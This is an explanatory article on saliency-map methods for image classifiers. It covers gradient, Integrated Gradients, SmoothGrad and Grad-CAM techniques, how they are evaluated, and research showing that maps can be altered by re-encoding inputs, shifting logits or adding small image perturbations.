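# Saliency maps, their reliability, and explaining image models in human concepts

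## How a saliency map explains an image classifier

A saliency map gives each pixel in an image a number for how important it was to a computer program's decision about that image. Researchers usually display these numbers as a heatmap. When a program labels a photograph "gazelle", bright spots on the map mark the pixels that supposedly mattered to the label. These programs are neural networks with millions of adjustable numbers, and nobody can read the reason for a decision directly off those numbers. Saliency maps are meant to help a doctor see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, or help a developer notice when a program reaches the right label for a bad reason.

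### From pixels to a score

An image classifier is a neural network that gives an image a score for each of a fixed set of classes. The image enters the network as a list of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers in all. The network processes this list in layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before it and applies a simple function to each sum. This function is usually the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The numbers that a layer produces for a given image are called that layer's activations. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the labels of a large set of example images.

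Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. In a convolutional layer, a small set of weights called a filter slides across the whole image. Its activations form a grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a network with five convolutional layers, followed by layers without this grid structure. The last layer had 1,000 outputs, one for each class in a training set of 1.2 million labelled photographs.

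Each of those final outputs is a logit, the raw score of a class before the network turns the scores into probabilities. Write S_c(x) for the logit of class c on image x. A formula called the softmax then gives the probability of the class:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_{k} \exp S_k}$$

The difference between logits and probabilities matters for explanation, because the probability of a class can rise while its logit stays the same. Suppose a network has only two classes, "cat" and "dog", each with a logit of 5. If the dog logit drops to 3, the probability of "cat" rises from 50 to 88 per cent, although the cat logit is still 5. Simonyan and colleagues gave this as their reason for using logits when they generated images typical of a class, and they built their saliency maps on logits too.

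The gradient of a logit with respect to a pixel value is the rate at which the logit changes when that value changes slightly and all the others stay fixed. A gradient of 0.3 means raising the value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.003. A negative gradient means the logit falls as the value rises. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes the gradients for all 150,528 values in a single pass from the logit back to the image.

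### The plain gradient and where it goes flat

The oldest of the methods that matter here uses those gradients as they are. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. There the size of a pixel's weight is a sensible measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any particular image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradients. So the map is

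$$M_c(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

with the largest of the three colour values kept for each pixel. The bright pixels are the ones that need the least change to move the logit the most. These maps do tend to fall on the object. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a public competition and had a 46.4 per cent error rate, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, although their network had never received any information about where objects were.

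This kind of map covers one image and one class, so it is a local explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) distinguish knowing the reasons for a specific decision, such as the rejection of one loan application, from knowing general patterns. By this distinction, an explanation of how a model behaves on a whole class of images is global. The saliency methods below all give local explanations.

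A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each gradient by the pixel value itself:

$$x \odot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. In a linear model the product of weight and pixel value is exactly what that pixel adds to the score, so the variant aims at contribution where the plain gradient aims at sensitivity. The pictures also look sharper. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, doubted how much credit the method deserves for that, since a black and white edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the product even when the gradients contain none. They also pointed to a blind spot. If black has the value 0, every black pixel gets an importance of 0, and a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background will never have the ball highlighted.

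Gradients have a deeper problem, which a function of one variable is enough to show. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

Suppose a function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the function is flat, so its gradient is 0 and the plain gradient method gives the input no importance, even though changing the input to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that a feature has already had its full effect and changing it slightly doesn't change the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) mentions that gradient times input can address saturation, but it doesn't here, because 2 × 0 is still 0.

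Sundararajan and colleagues' remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the image with a baseline, a reference image x′ that stands for the absence of any signal. For photographs they chose a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image, collects the gradient at every point on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance covered. For pixel i,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

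where F is the output to be explained, which may be a probability or a logit, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps.

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 along the second half, so its average is ½. Integrated Gradients multiplies this average by the distance, 2, and gives the input an importance of 1, where the plain gradient gives 0. Both calculations are correct, but the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change at the input, while Integrated Gradients measures the effect of moving all the way from the baseline to the input. Its result therefore depends on the baseline, and with a baseline of 1, where f has already reached its maximum, Integrated Gradients also gives 0.

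The value of 1 in the example equals f(2) − f(0). The importances that Integrated Gradients gives to the pixels always add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. This makes Integrated Gradients an attribution method, one that divides a model's output among the input pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) had earlier proposed another attribution method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. Their method passes the output score back through the network layer by layer and keeps its total the same in each layer.

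### Maps that are easier to look at

The remaining methods mostly respond to a complaint about appearance. Plain gradient maps are speckled, with bright pixels strewn over the background as well as the object. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the speckle came from meaningless jitter in the gradient. They took a photograph, moved a very short way from it in a random direction, and tracked the gradient at a single pixel. The start and end images looked identical to a person and the network classified every image on the way correctly, but the gradient swung sharply. SmoothGrad averages the jitter out. It adds random noise to the image many times, makes a map of each noisy copy, and takes the mean:

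$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_j), \qquad g_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here n is the number of copies and σ is the strength of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. The same averaging also works with any other gradient method.

Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass itself. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the signal at a ReLU whose input was negative when the image went through the network. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a second block, which stops any signal that is itself negative:

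$$R_{\text{below}} = R_{\text{above}} \cdot \mathbf{1}[z > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{above}} > 0]$$

In this formula, z is the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, R_above is the signal arriving from the layer above, R_below is the signal that continues towards the image, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The method was meant to keep only what raises the output, and it produces very crisp pictures, but the result is no longer the gradient of any particular function. Springenberg and colleagues call it an "imputed version" of the gradient. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, add that the method cannot identify pixels that counted against the class.

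Guided Backpropagation also produces nearly the same picture whichever class one asks about, so that on a photograph of a cat and a dog the map for "cat" and the map for "dog" look alike. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted maps that separate the two. They gave up on single pixels and worked with the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps tend to respond to whole parts of objects and still keep their rough position. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map A^k a weight, the average gradient of the class's logit over the Z positions in that map:

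$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and drops whatever is negative:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM produces a coarse map, which for two widely used networks of the time is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Software stretches this grid over the photograph, where it appears as a soft blob. To recover fine detail, Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied the stretched map by a Guided Backpropagation map and named the result Guided Grad-CAM.

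Selvaraju and colleagues used Grad-CAM on a classifier they had trained on pictures from an image search engine to tell doctors from nurses. The classifier did well on further pictures from the same source but reached only 82 per cent accuracy at test time. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78 per cent of the doctors were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors to the training set, the new classifier reached 90 per cent accuracy on a more balanced test set.

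### Why there is no answer key

In that case, a head count and a retrained model confirmed what the map had suggested. Usually no such confirmation is available. To judge whether a saliency map is right, one would need to know how much each pixel truly mattered to the network's decision. A person can outline the gazelle in a photograph, but the network may have relied on the grass. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a butterfly picture, it also highlighted the leaf under the insect. The map could be wrong, or the network could be using leaves to recognise butterflies. To tell which, one would already need to understand how the network reaches its answers, which is what the map was supposed to explain.

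The speckle in plain gradient maps raises the same difficulty. Smilkov and colleagues treated it as noise, but they conceded that the scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision, in which case smoothing them away would make the map worse. They said no ground truth existed for a more exact comparison, so they compared the methods by eye on a random sample of 200 images.

Wang and colleagues treat the values in a saliency map as unknowns to be solved for. The map has one unknown for each input in the image, but the classifier's prediction is a single number, so completeness supplies only one equation, which infinitely many maps satisfy.

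One way to test a saliency map is to delete the pixels it marks as important and see whether the score drops. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that a photograph with holes in it is unlike anything the network met in training, so the score might drop for that reason alone. They reported that no test they could think of could separate the effects of the damaged image from those of a badly behaved model or a badly behaved method. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of each image, recorded how much the score changed, and used the result as a reference for judging their maps. Grad-CAM had a rank correlation of 0.254 with this reference and Guided Backpropagation had 0.168, where 1 would mean the same ordering of importance and 0 no relation. Grad-CAM did better, but both correlations are low, and the reference is itself a kind of saliency map that depends on assumptions about what covering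 a patch does.

Sundararajan and colleagues turned instead to axioms, properties that any acceptable method should have. One is that if the image and the baseline differ in a single feature and get different predictions, that feature must get some importance. The plain gradient breaks this rule in the saturation example. Another is that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same maps, even if their internal structures differ. These axioms rule out some methods but don't settle which one to use. For example, the function min(x₁, x₂) returns the smaller of two inputs. With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero for both, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from the economics of sharing costs, switches the inputs on one at a time in every possible order, averages the effects, and gives each input ½. Both sets of credits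 add up to the output of 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues admitted that preferring one method over the other seems somewhat subjective. They argued that Integrated Gradients was the only method in its family to treat interchangeable inputs alike. But Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they offer four new sets of axioms that single out the method.

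Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from this history that the question of which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually badly posed, because each map follows from its own assumptions. Such conflicts are common, and the paper cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The conclusion seems right for a case like min(x₁, x₂), where both answers describe the function accurately. But some maps can still be faulted, because a map meant to explain a particular network has to depend on that network. An experimenter can check this without knowing any pixel's true importance.

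### Faithful to the model, understandable to a person

Saliency maps are hard to judge partly because people want them to be both faithful and easy to read. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows what the model used. Selvaraju and colleagues describe it as the ability to accurately explain the function the model has learned, and they expect it to trade off against ease of reading. For example, a complete printout of the network's weights would be perfectly faithful, but no one could understand it.

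The other demand is that the reader can understand the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as the ability to explain a machine-learning system to a human, or to present it in terms a human can understand. Studying the model alone therefore can't establish that an explanation is interpretable. In 2017 they complained that most claims of interpretability relied on "you'll know it when you see it", and they proposed three levels of evaluation to replace that standard.

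Application-grounded evaluation, which gives the strongest evidence and is the most expensive, tests an explanation with its intended users as they do their real work. If a map is meant to help doctors with diagnoses, doctors use it to make diagnoses and the researcher counts the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to compare the result with how much an explanation from another human helps.

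Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay volunteers can take part. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an input and an explanation, or say what would have to change in the input for the output to change. In one such study, Selvaraju and colleagues showed 43 online workers maps for photographs that contained two kinds of object and asked which kind each map depicted. The workers were right 61 per cent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44 per cent with Guided Backpropagation. The result is evidence that people can identify the class from the map, but it does not show whether the classifier used the pixels the map highlights.

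Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal property, such as how few features an explanation mentions, to measure the explanation's quality without involving people. It takes little time and money, but choosing a property that can stand in for quality is hard. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider this method most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model being evaluated.

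A map can meet either demand and fail the other. A program that traced the outline of the largest object in any photograph, without consulting the classifier, would produce crisp maps that viewers found convincing but that contained no information about the classifier. Adebayo and colleagues found that several published methods fail tests designed to detect maps that don't depend on the classifier. The plain gradient has the opposite weakness. It gives the exact slope of the logit at each pixel, and its speckle is accurate if scattered pixels really do drive the decision, but a person looking at the speckle still can't say why the network answered "gazelle".

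## Maps that change when the prediction does not

If a saliency map shows what a classifier used, it should stay the same when the classifier processes the same picture in the same way. Researchers have found at least three ways to change the map without changing the output. They can store the pixel values on another scale and adjust the network to match, add the same amount to every logit (which leaves the probabilities unchanged), or alter the picture too slightly for anyone to see. Each of these breaks a different set of methods and needs a different remedy.

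### Storing the picture differently

Software can store a grey picture with black as 0 and white as 1, or with black as −1 and white as 0. The picture looks the same, and a network can work with either scale if its first layer adjusts for the difference. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, argued that an explanation shouldn't depend on this choice. Their requirement, which they named input invariance, is that a saliency method should be exactly as sensitive to a transformation of the input as the model is, so the map shouldn't change if the model's output doesn't.

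A neuron in the first layer adds a constant called the bias to its weighted sum of the pixel values, so that z = w·x + b. Suppose an experimenter adds the same list of numbers m to every image and replaces the bias b with b − w·m. Then

$$z' = w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b = z$$

Every neuron in the first layer produces the same output as before, so the later layers and the logits don't change either. The weights and the gradient of every logit are also the same.

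A neuron with weights (2, 1), bias 0 and input (0.5, 0) has an output of 1. Subtracting 1 from both inputs turns them into (−0.5, −1), and changing the bias to 0 − (−2 − 1) = 3 keeps the output at −1 − 1 + 3 = 1. The gradient is still (2, 1), but the saliency map given by gradient times input changes from (1, 0) to (−1, −1). The first map attributes the output entirely to the first input, while the second counts both inputs equally against the output.

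Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) prove in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* that any logit of a ReLU network equals the sum of its gradient-times-input values plus a term for the biases. In the example, these two parts are 1 + 0 in the first encoding and −2 + 3 in the second. Re-encoding changes how the logit is divided between the pixels and the biases, and gradient times input shows only the pixels' part.

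Kindermans and colleagues tested saliency methods on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 units on digits stored with values from 0 to 1. They then changed only the biases to make a second network that took the same digits with values from −1 to 0. Both networks reached 98.3 per cent accuracy. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, and so did PatternNet, a related method that uses patterns estimated from data.

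The attribution methods gave mixed results, depending on their reference point. Besides Integrated Gradients, Kindermans and colleagues tested Deep Taylor Decomposition, which needs a reference point for each neuron. With zeros as the reference, it is the same as Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. PatternAttribution, from an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, instead calculates the reference from how inputs and outputs vary together across the dataset, which doesn't change when a constant is added to every image.

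| Method | Same shift for every pixel | Checkerboard or cat added |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | map changes | map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | map changes | map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | map stays the same | map changes |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, reference of zeros | map changes | map changes |
| Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternAttribution reference | map stays the same | map stays the same |

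SmoothGrad passed or failed along with whichever method it averaged.

The right-hand column comes from a stronger version of the test. The derivation allows m to vary between pixels, so Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every digit and used the biases to cancel it. The checkerboard then appeared in the maps. The black baseline failed because they had defined it as a uniform image set to the lowest value in the data, which can match a uniform shift but not a checkerboard.

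They also worked backwards from a map they wanted. For one digit x and a hand-drawn cat ŝ, they solved for the shift that makes gradient times input equal to the cat:

$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\partial f/\partial x} - x$$

with the division done pixel by pixel. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible, since without the limit the map would have shown only the cat. Every attribution method except PatternAttribution then displayed a cat as the explanation for a digit.

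Ordinary preprocessing often shifts all pixels by a constant, but adding a cat to every image would have to be deliberate. It also depends on the kind of network. The MNIST network could cancel the cat because it had a separate bias for each unit, whereas a convolutional filter uses the same bias at every position, which can cancel a uniform shift but generally not a cat. Kindermans and colleagues concede that a person would notice the cat, but they doubt that anyone would notice the equivalent in an audio or language model. Normalising the data to undo the shift would let many of the methods pass, but they warn that this deals with only one transformation at a time.

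### What zero stands for

*Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) objects that the test is unfair to a baseline of zeros. When the encoding changes, the black baseline's values shift with those of the images, but the zero baseline's values stay the same. On MNIST, zeros encode black in the first encoding and white in the second, so Integrated Gradients compared the digit with a black image in one run and a white image in the other.

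In the single-neuron example, zeros in the second encoding correspond to (1, 1) in the first, where the output is 3. Integrated Gradients gives (−1, −1), which sums to −2, the change in output from 3 to 1. Both maps are therefore correct, but they compare the input with different baselines. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* found that shifting the zero baseline along with the images restored the original map, for both uniform and non-uniform shifts.

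This agrees with an earlier proof in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) that a family of methods, including the cost-sharing method behind Integrated Gradients, gives the same attributions after a change of units. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of converting an input from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The attribution stays the same if the input, baseline and model are all converted. Changing a baseline of 0 °F to 0 °C would break this condition, because those are different temperatures.

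The objection therefore holds for Integrated Gradients, and it also explains the cat. In the shifted encoding, a baseline of zeros stands for a picture containing a faint negative of the cat, so comparing the input with that picture produces a cat. The objection doesn't apply to gradient times input or Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which have zero built in and offer no baseline to convert. Users of Integrated Gradients still have to choose the baseline themselves.

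That choice affects both parts of the formula, which *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates into the distance from the baseline and the gradients accumulated along the way. Because of the distance term, Integrated Gradients has the same kind of blind spot as gradient times input. Any pixel that matches the baseline gets no importance, as *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) demonstrates on photographs with a black baseline. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline for skin images because black is strongly associated with melanoma, and the map would give almost no importance to a dark lesion.

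The gradients are also accumulated along a straight path from a black image to the photograph, and the images on that path are unlike those the network trained on. Sarpong and Commey point out that the training data do not constrain the gradients there. A blurred copy of the photograph is a more natural starting point, or baseline. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines on 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, using DiffID, a quality score where higher is better. Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy. Scores for the paper's proposed variant ranged only from 0.314 to 0.345.

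One remedy, which *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* calls expected gradients, uses the whole dataset as the baseline, so no single pixel value is unimportant by default. Another remedy is to choose a baseline that fits the question. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains the classification of microscope slides by comparing a slide that contains a tumour with patches from slides that don't. A baseline of zeros might represent something unintended in that network, and the dataset average tends to favour the more common class. The opposite-class baseline is still a choice, but a pathologist can at least understand the comparison.

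### Adding the same amount to every logit

The plain gradient passed every version of the re-encoding test. It fails a test that leaves the image alone and alters only the logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that the softmax depends only on differences between logits. If a function g(x) is added to every logit, it cancels:

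$$\frac{e^{S_c + g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k + g}} = \frac{e^{g}\, e^{S_c}}{e^{g} \sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of g. Since g can be any function, the gradient of a single logit can take any form without changing the probabilities.

Two networks can give the same probabilities for every input but have different saliency maps. Suppose each network has one input x and two classes. The first has logits 3x and x, and the second has logits 0 and −2x, which are the first network's logits minus 3x. Both give the first class a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), but the gradient of the first logit is 3 in the first network and 0 in the second. A plain gradient map of that logit would mark the input as important in the first network and irrelevant in the second.

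Sundararajan and colleagues' axiom requires networks with the same output to have the same maps, but it doesn't specify what counts as the output, so it doesn't settle whether these two networks' maps should match. If the logits are the output, the networks are different and their maps may differ. But the decision depends only on which logit is largest. Etmann and colleagues similarly argue that the differences between scores carry information about the decision, while a single score need not.

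*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a widely used network trained on ImageNet. The experiment deliberately altered the network without changing its probabilities, then computed heatmaps at the last convolutional layer. Heatmaps based on logits were badly distorted and tended to highlight the upper left corner whatever class the network had assigned, while heatmaps based on probabilities did not change. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) makes a theoretical argument that two ordinary training runs could also produce networks with the same probabilities but very different logit gradients.

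The remedy is to differentiate something that g can't affect, either the probability or the difference between two logits. In the example, both networks have the same slope for the probability P, 2P(1 − P), and the same slope for the difference between the logits, 2. However, the slope of the probability almost vanishes when the network is confident. At x = 5 it is about 0.00009. Srinivas and Fleuret warn of a similar effect in gradients of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, where noise can easily swamp such small values. The difference between logits keeps its slope, but it requires choosing a second class. Etmann and colleagues choose the class whose boundary is closest to the image, so that the map shows what sets the image apart from that class.

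*Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) extends the argument to networks whose raw output goes through some other final step, such as one that keeps only the direction of a vector. Derivatives of the final prediction depend only on the function the network computes, while derivatives of the raw output depend on how the network represents that function. The paper also notes that maps computed at internal layers, as in Grad-CAM, can differ between two networks even when their input gradients agree. Replacing the logit with the probability therefore protects Grad-CAM against an added g, but not against every difference in how two networks arrange their inner layers. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies the same kind of test to gradients with respect to the weights, and checks whether decisions such as which weights to delete stay the same when the network is rewritten without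 changing its function.

Even if logit gradients can look like anything, in practice they tend to fall on the object. As a possible explanation, Srinivas and Fleuret read the logit for "gazelle", up to a constant, as the logarithm of how probable a picture is among pictures of gazelles. The logit's gradient then shows which changes would make the picture more typical of gazelles. On this reading, the maps look sensible because the network has learned what gazelle pictures look like, and they needn't show what it uses to tell gazelles from other animals.

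To test the idea, they trained four 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The first was trained normally and reached 78.0 per cent accuracy. The second had an extra training term that moved its implicit picture of each class closer to the data (72.2 per cent), the third had a term that moved this picture further away (74.9 per cent), and the fourth had a penalty on large gradients (76.6 per cent). The researchers then replaced the pixels that each network's map ranked as least important and measured how much accuracy remained. The second and fourth networks kept the most accuracy and the third kept the least, which fits the hypothesis.

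More robust networks might cope better with damaged pictures, so Srinivas and Fleuret repeated the test with the ordinary network as the only classifier, using each of the four sets of maps to choose the pixels. The maps from the second and fourth networks worked better than the ordinary network's own. That is hard to explain if a logit gradient mainly reflects what its own network uses. The test relies on replacing pixels, which has the weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues criticized, but Srinivas and Fleuret consider the evidence strong enough to advise practitioners against using logit gradients at all.

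In their appendix, they also warn about switching to gradients of the loss. Adding a fine ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss changes its value by at most ε but can change its slope by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the value changes by at most 0.001 and the slope by up to 10. Such ripples would also give very different gradients for two almost identical images.

### Changes too small to see

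Real networks behave much like that. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, left the network alone and looked for a change δ to the image that would alter the map as much as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_i |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon$$

where I is the map, D measures how much it has changed, and the predicted class must stay the same. The attack takes 300 small steps, each in the direction that increases D, and cuts back any change larger than ε. In a ReLU network the necessary second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the researchers calculated the steps on a copy with smooth curves in place of the ReLUs. They then checked the results on the original network.

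Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of D. The first reduces the importance of the pixels that had the most, the second moves the map's centre of mass as far as it can, and the third concentrates importance in a region the attacker chooses. The main test used 512 correctly classified ImageNet photographs and SqueezeNet, a compact network, and a further test used CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller pictures. They made the maps with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a refinement of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation. They compared the maps from before and after the attack using the rank correlation of all pixels and the overlap between the two lists of the 1,000 most important pixels.

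Even random noise, which moved every pixel up or down by 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, reduced the average overlap to below 30 per cent for all three methods. The deliberate attacks were far more effective, without changing the label or altering the network's confidence by much. In one case the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map now marked a cloud above it as important. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

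The overlap figure somewhat overstates the change a viewer would notice, because random noise left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact. But the attack on the centre of mass changed the maps visibly. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the distance the centre moved matched the perceived change better than either of their other measures.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and made the map match a picture of their choice. For a target map h^t, they searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

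$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\, \|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

where h is the map and f the network's output. The first term pulls the map towards the target and the second holds the output still. A photograph of a dog got the map of a cat, and another got a map with a written message that the explanation had been manipulated. The researchers attacked six methods on a network called VGG-16, with 100 images for each. Every classification stayed the same, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. PatternAttribution and Guided Backpropagation, which had both passed the re-encoding test, were among the six.

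Curvature explains why this is possible. If the image changes by a small δ, the gradient changes by roughly Hδ, where H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives and records how fast each slope changes. In a linear model H is zero, and no attack can move the map. The simplest vulnerable model applies a curved function g to a weighted sum, S = g(w·x), and there each importance changes, relative to its old value, by

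$$\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\; w\cdot\delta$$

If an attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, w·δ equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights. That sum grows with the number of inputs. If the weights are all the same size and their squares add up to 1, the sum is 10 for 100 inputs and 388 for the 150,528 values in a colour photograph. Changing each input by 0.01 then gives a w·δ of 0.1 for 100 inputs and 3.9 for the photograph. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found the small CIFAR-10 pictures harder to attack than ImageNet photographs.

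In this simple model, the change that disturbs the map most also disturbs the prediction most. In deep networks, these two changes can differ. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between their directions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that they can be at right angles, which lets an attacker change the map without changing the label.

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the same thing geometrically. All the images with a given score form a surface, and the gradient stands perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it keeps the score and tips the perpendicular in a new direction. ReLU networks have surfaces made of flat pieces that meet at kinks. To get a bound, the researchers replaced the ReLU with a rounded version, the softplus:

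$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

A large β gives a sharp corner, almost a ReLU, and a small β gives a gentle bend. For two images p and q on the same surface, they prove that

$$\|h(p) - h(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,q) \le \beta\, C\, d(p,q)$$

Here h is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ_max is the sharpest curvature nearby, d is the distance along the surface and C depends on the weights. Lowering β therefore limits how far an attacker can move the map.

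Their remedy is to compute the map on a copy of the network with β around 1 and leave the classifier unchanged. On manipulated images, this restored a map close to the original for every method they tried. SmoothGrad has a similar effect. For a single-layer network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that averaging over noise of a particular shape is the same as smoothing with the softplus. The softplus version needs only one pass through the network, while SmoothGrad typically needs 10 to 50. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map, but with much less success.

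### A wrong map or an unstable network

Ghorbani and colleagues don't claim that their attacks break the saliency methods. The plain gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at one exact image, both before and after the attack. The two maps differ because the network's sensitivity differs between the two images. By this account, the smoothed maps are less accurate, since they describe a smoother function than the one that made the prediction.

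That defence works for the plain gradient, but less well for a doctor who uses the map to decide where to take a biopsy, one of Ghorbani and colleagues' examples. A second scan of the same patient will differ from the first by some random noise, and random noise was enough to replace most of the top 1,000 pixels. A gradient that holds only at one exact image can be correct and still not show the doctor where the disease is.

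If the instability belongs to the network, training a steadier network should produce better maps from the same method. Etmann and colleagues come near to testing this. They trained networks with a penalty on the gradient of the loss, and varied its strength to get different degrees of robustness, meaning the distance from an image to the nearest one that the network classifies differently. They did not measure whether the maps were stable. They measured how closely each map resembled its image, using a quantity they call alignment:

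$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x \cdot \nabla S(x)|}{\|\nabla S(x)\|}$$

In a linear two-class model without a bias, alignment equals robustness. On ImageNet, networks with a higher median robustness also had a higher median alignment, and the object's outlines were easier to see in their maps. On MNIST, alignment rose with robustness and then levelled off. Etmann and colleagues found no visible correlation between the two for individual ImageNet photographs, so a clear map is weak evidence that the network is robust on that photograph. They also caution against equating alignment with interpretability. Alignment changes with the pixel encoding because the numerator of its formula is the sum of gradient times input.

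*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) distinguishes a stable label from a stable map, and cites work in which some training methods meant to stabilise the label also stabilised the map. The two are linked by a limit on how fast the network's output can change as the image changes. Together with the clearer maps from Etmann and colleagues' robust networks, this supports the view that much of the trouble lies in the network. However, according to Etmann and colleagues, every known method of robust training lowers accuracy.

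Recent work on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them together, uses a milder stability requirement. Shifting a photograph slightly usually leaves the prediction about the same, so *DAVE* (2026) requires the map to shift with the picture. It enforces this by averaging over slightly transformed copies of the image, which removes grid-like patterns that come from the patches. *DAVE* acknowledges that these patterns contribute to the network's behaviour, but they vary so little between images that they explain little about any single prediction. The resulting map is easier to read but leaves out part of what the network computes.

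## Maps that do not change when the model does

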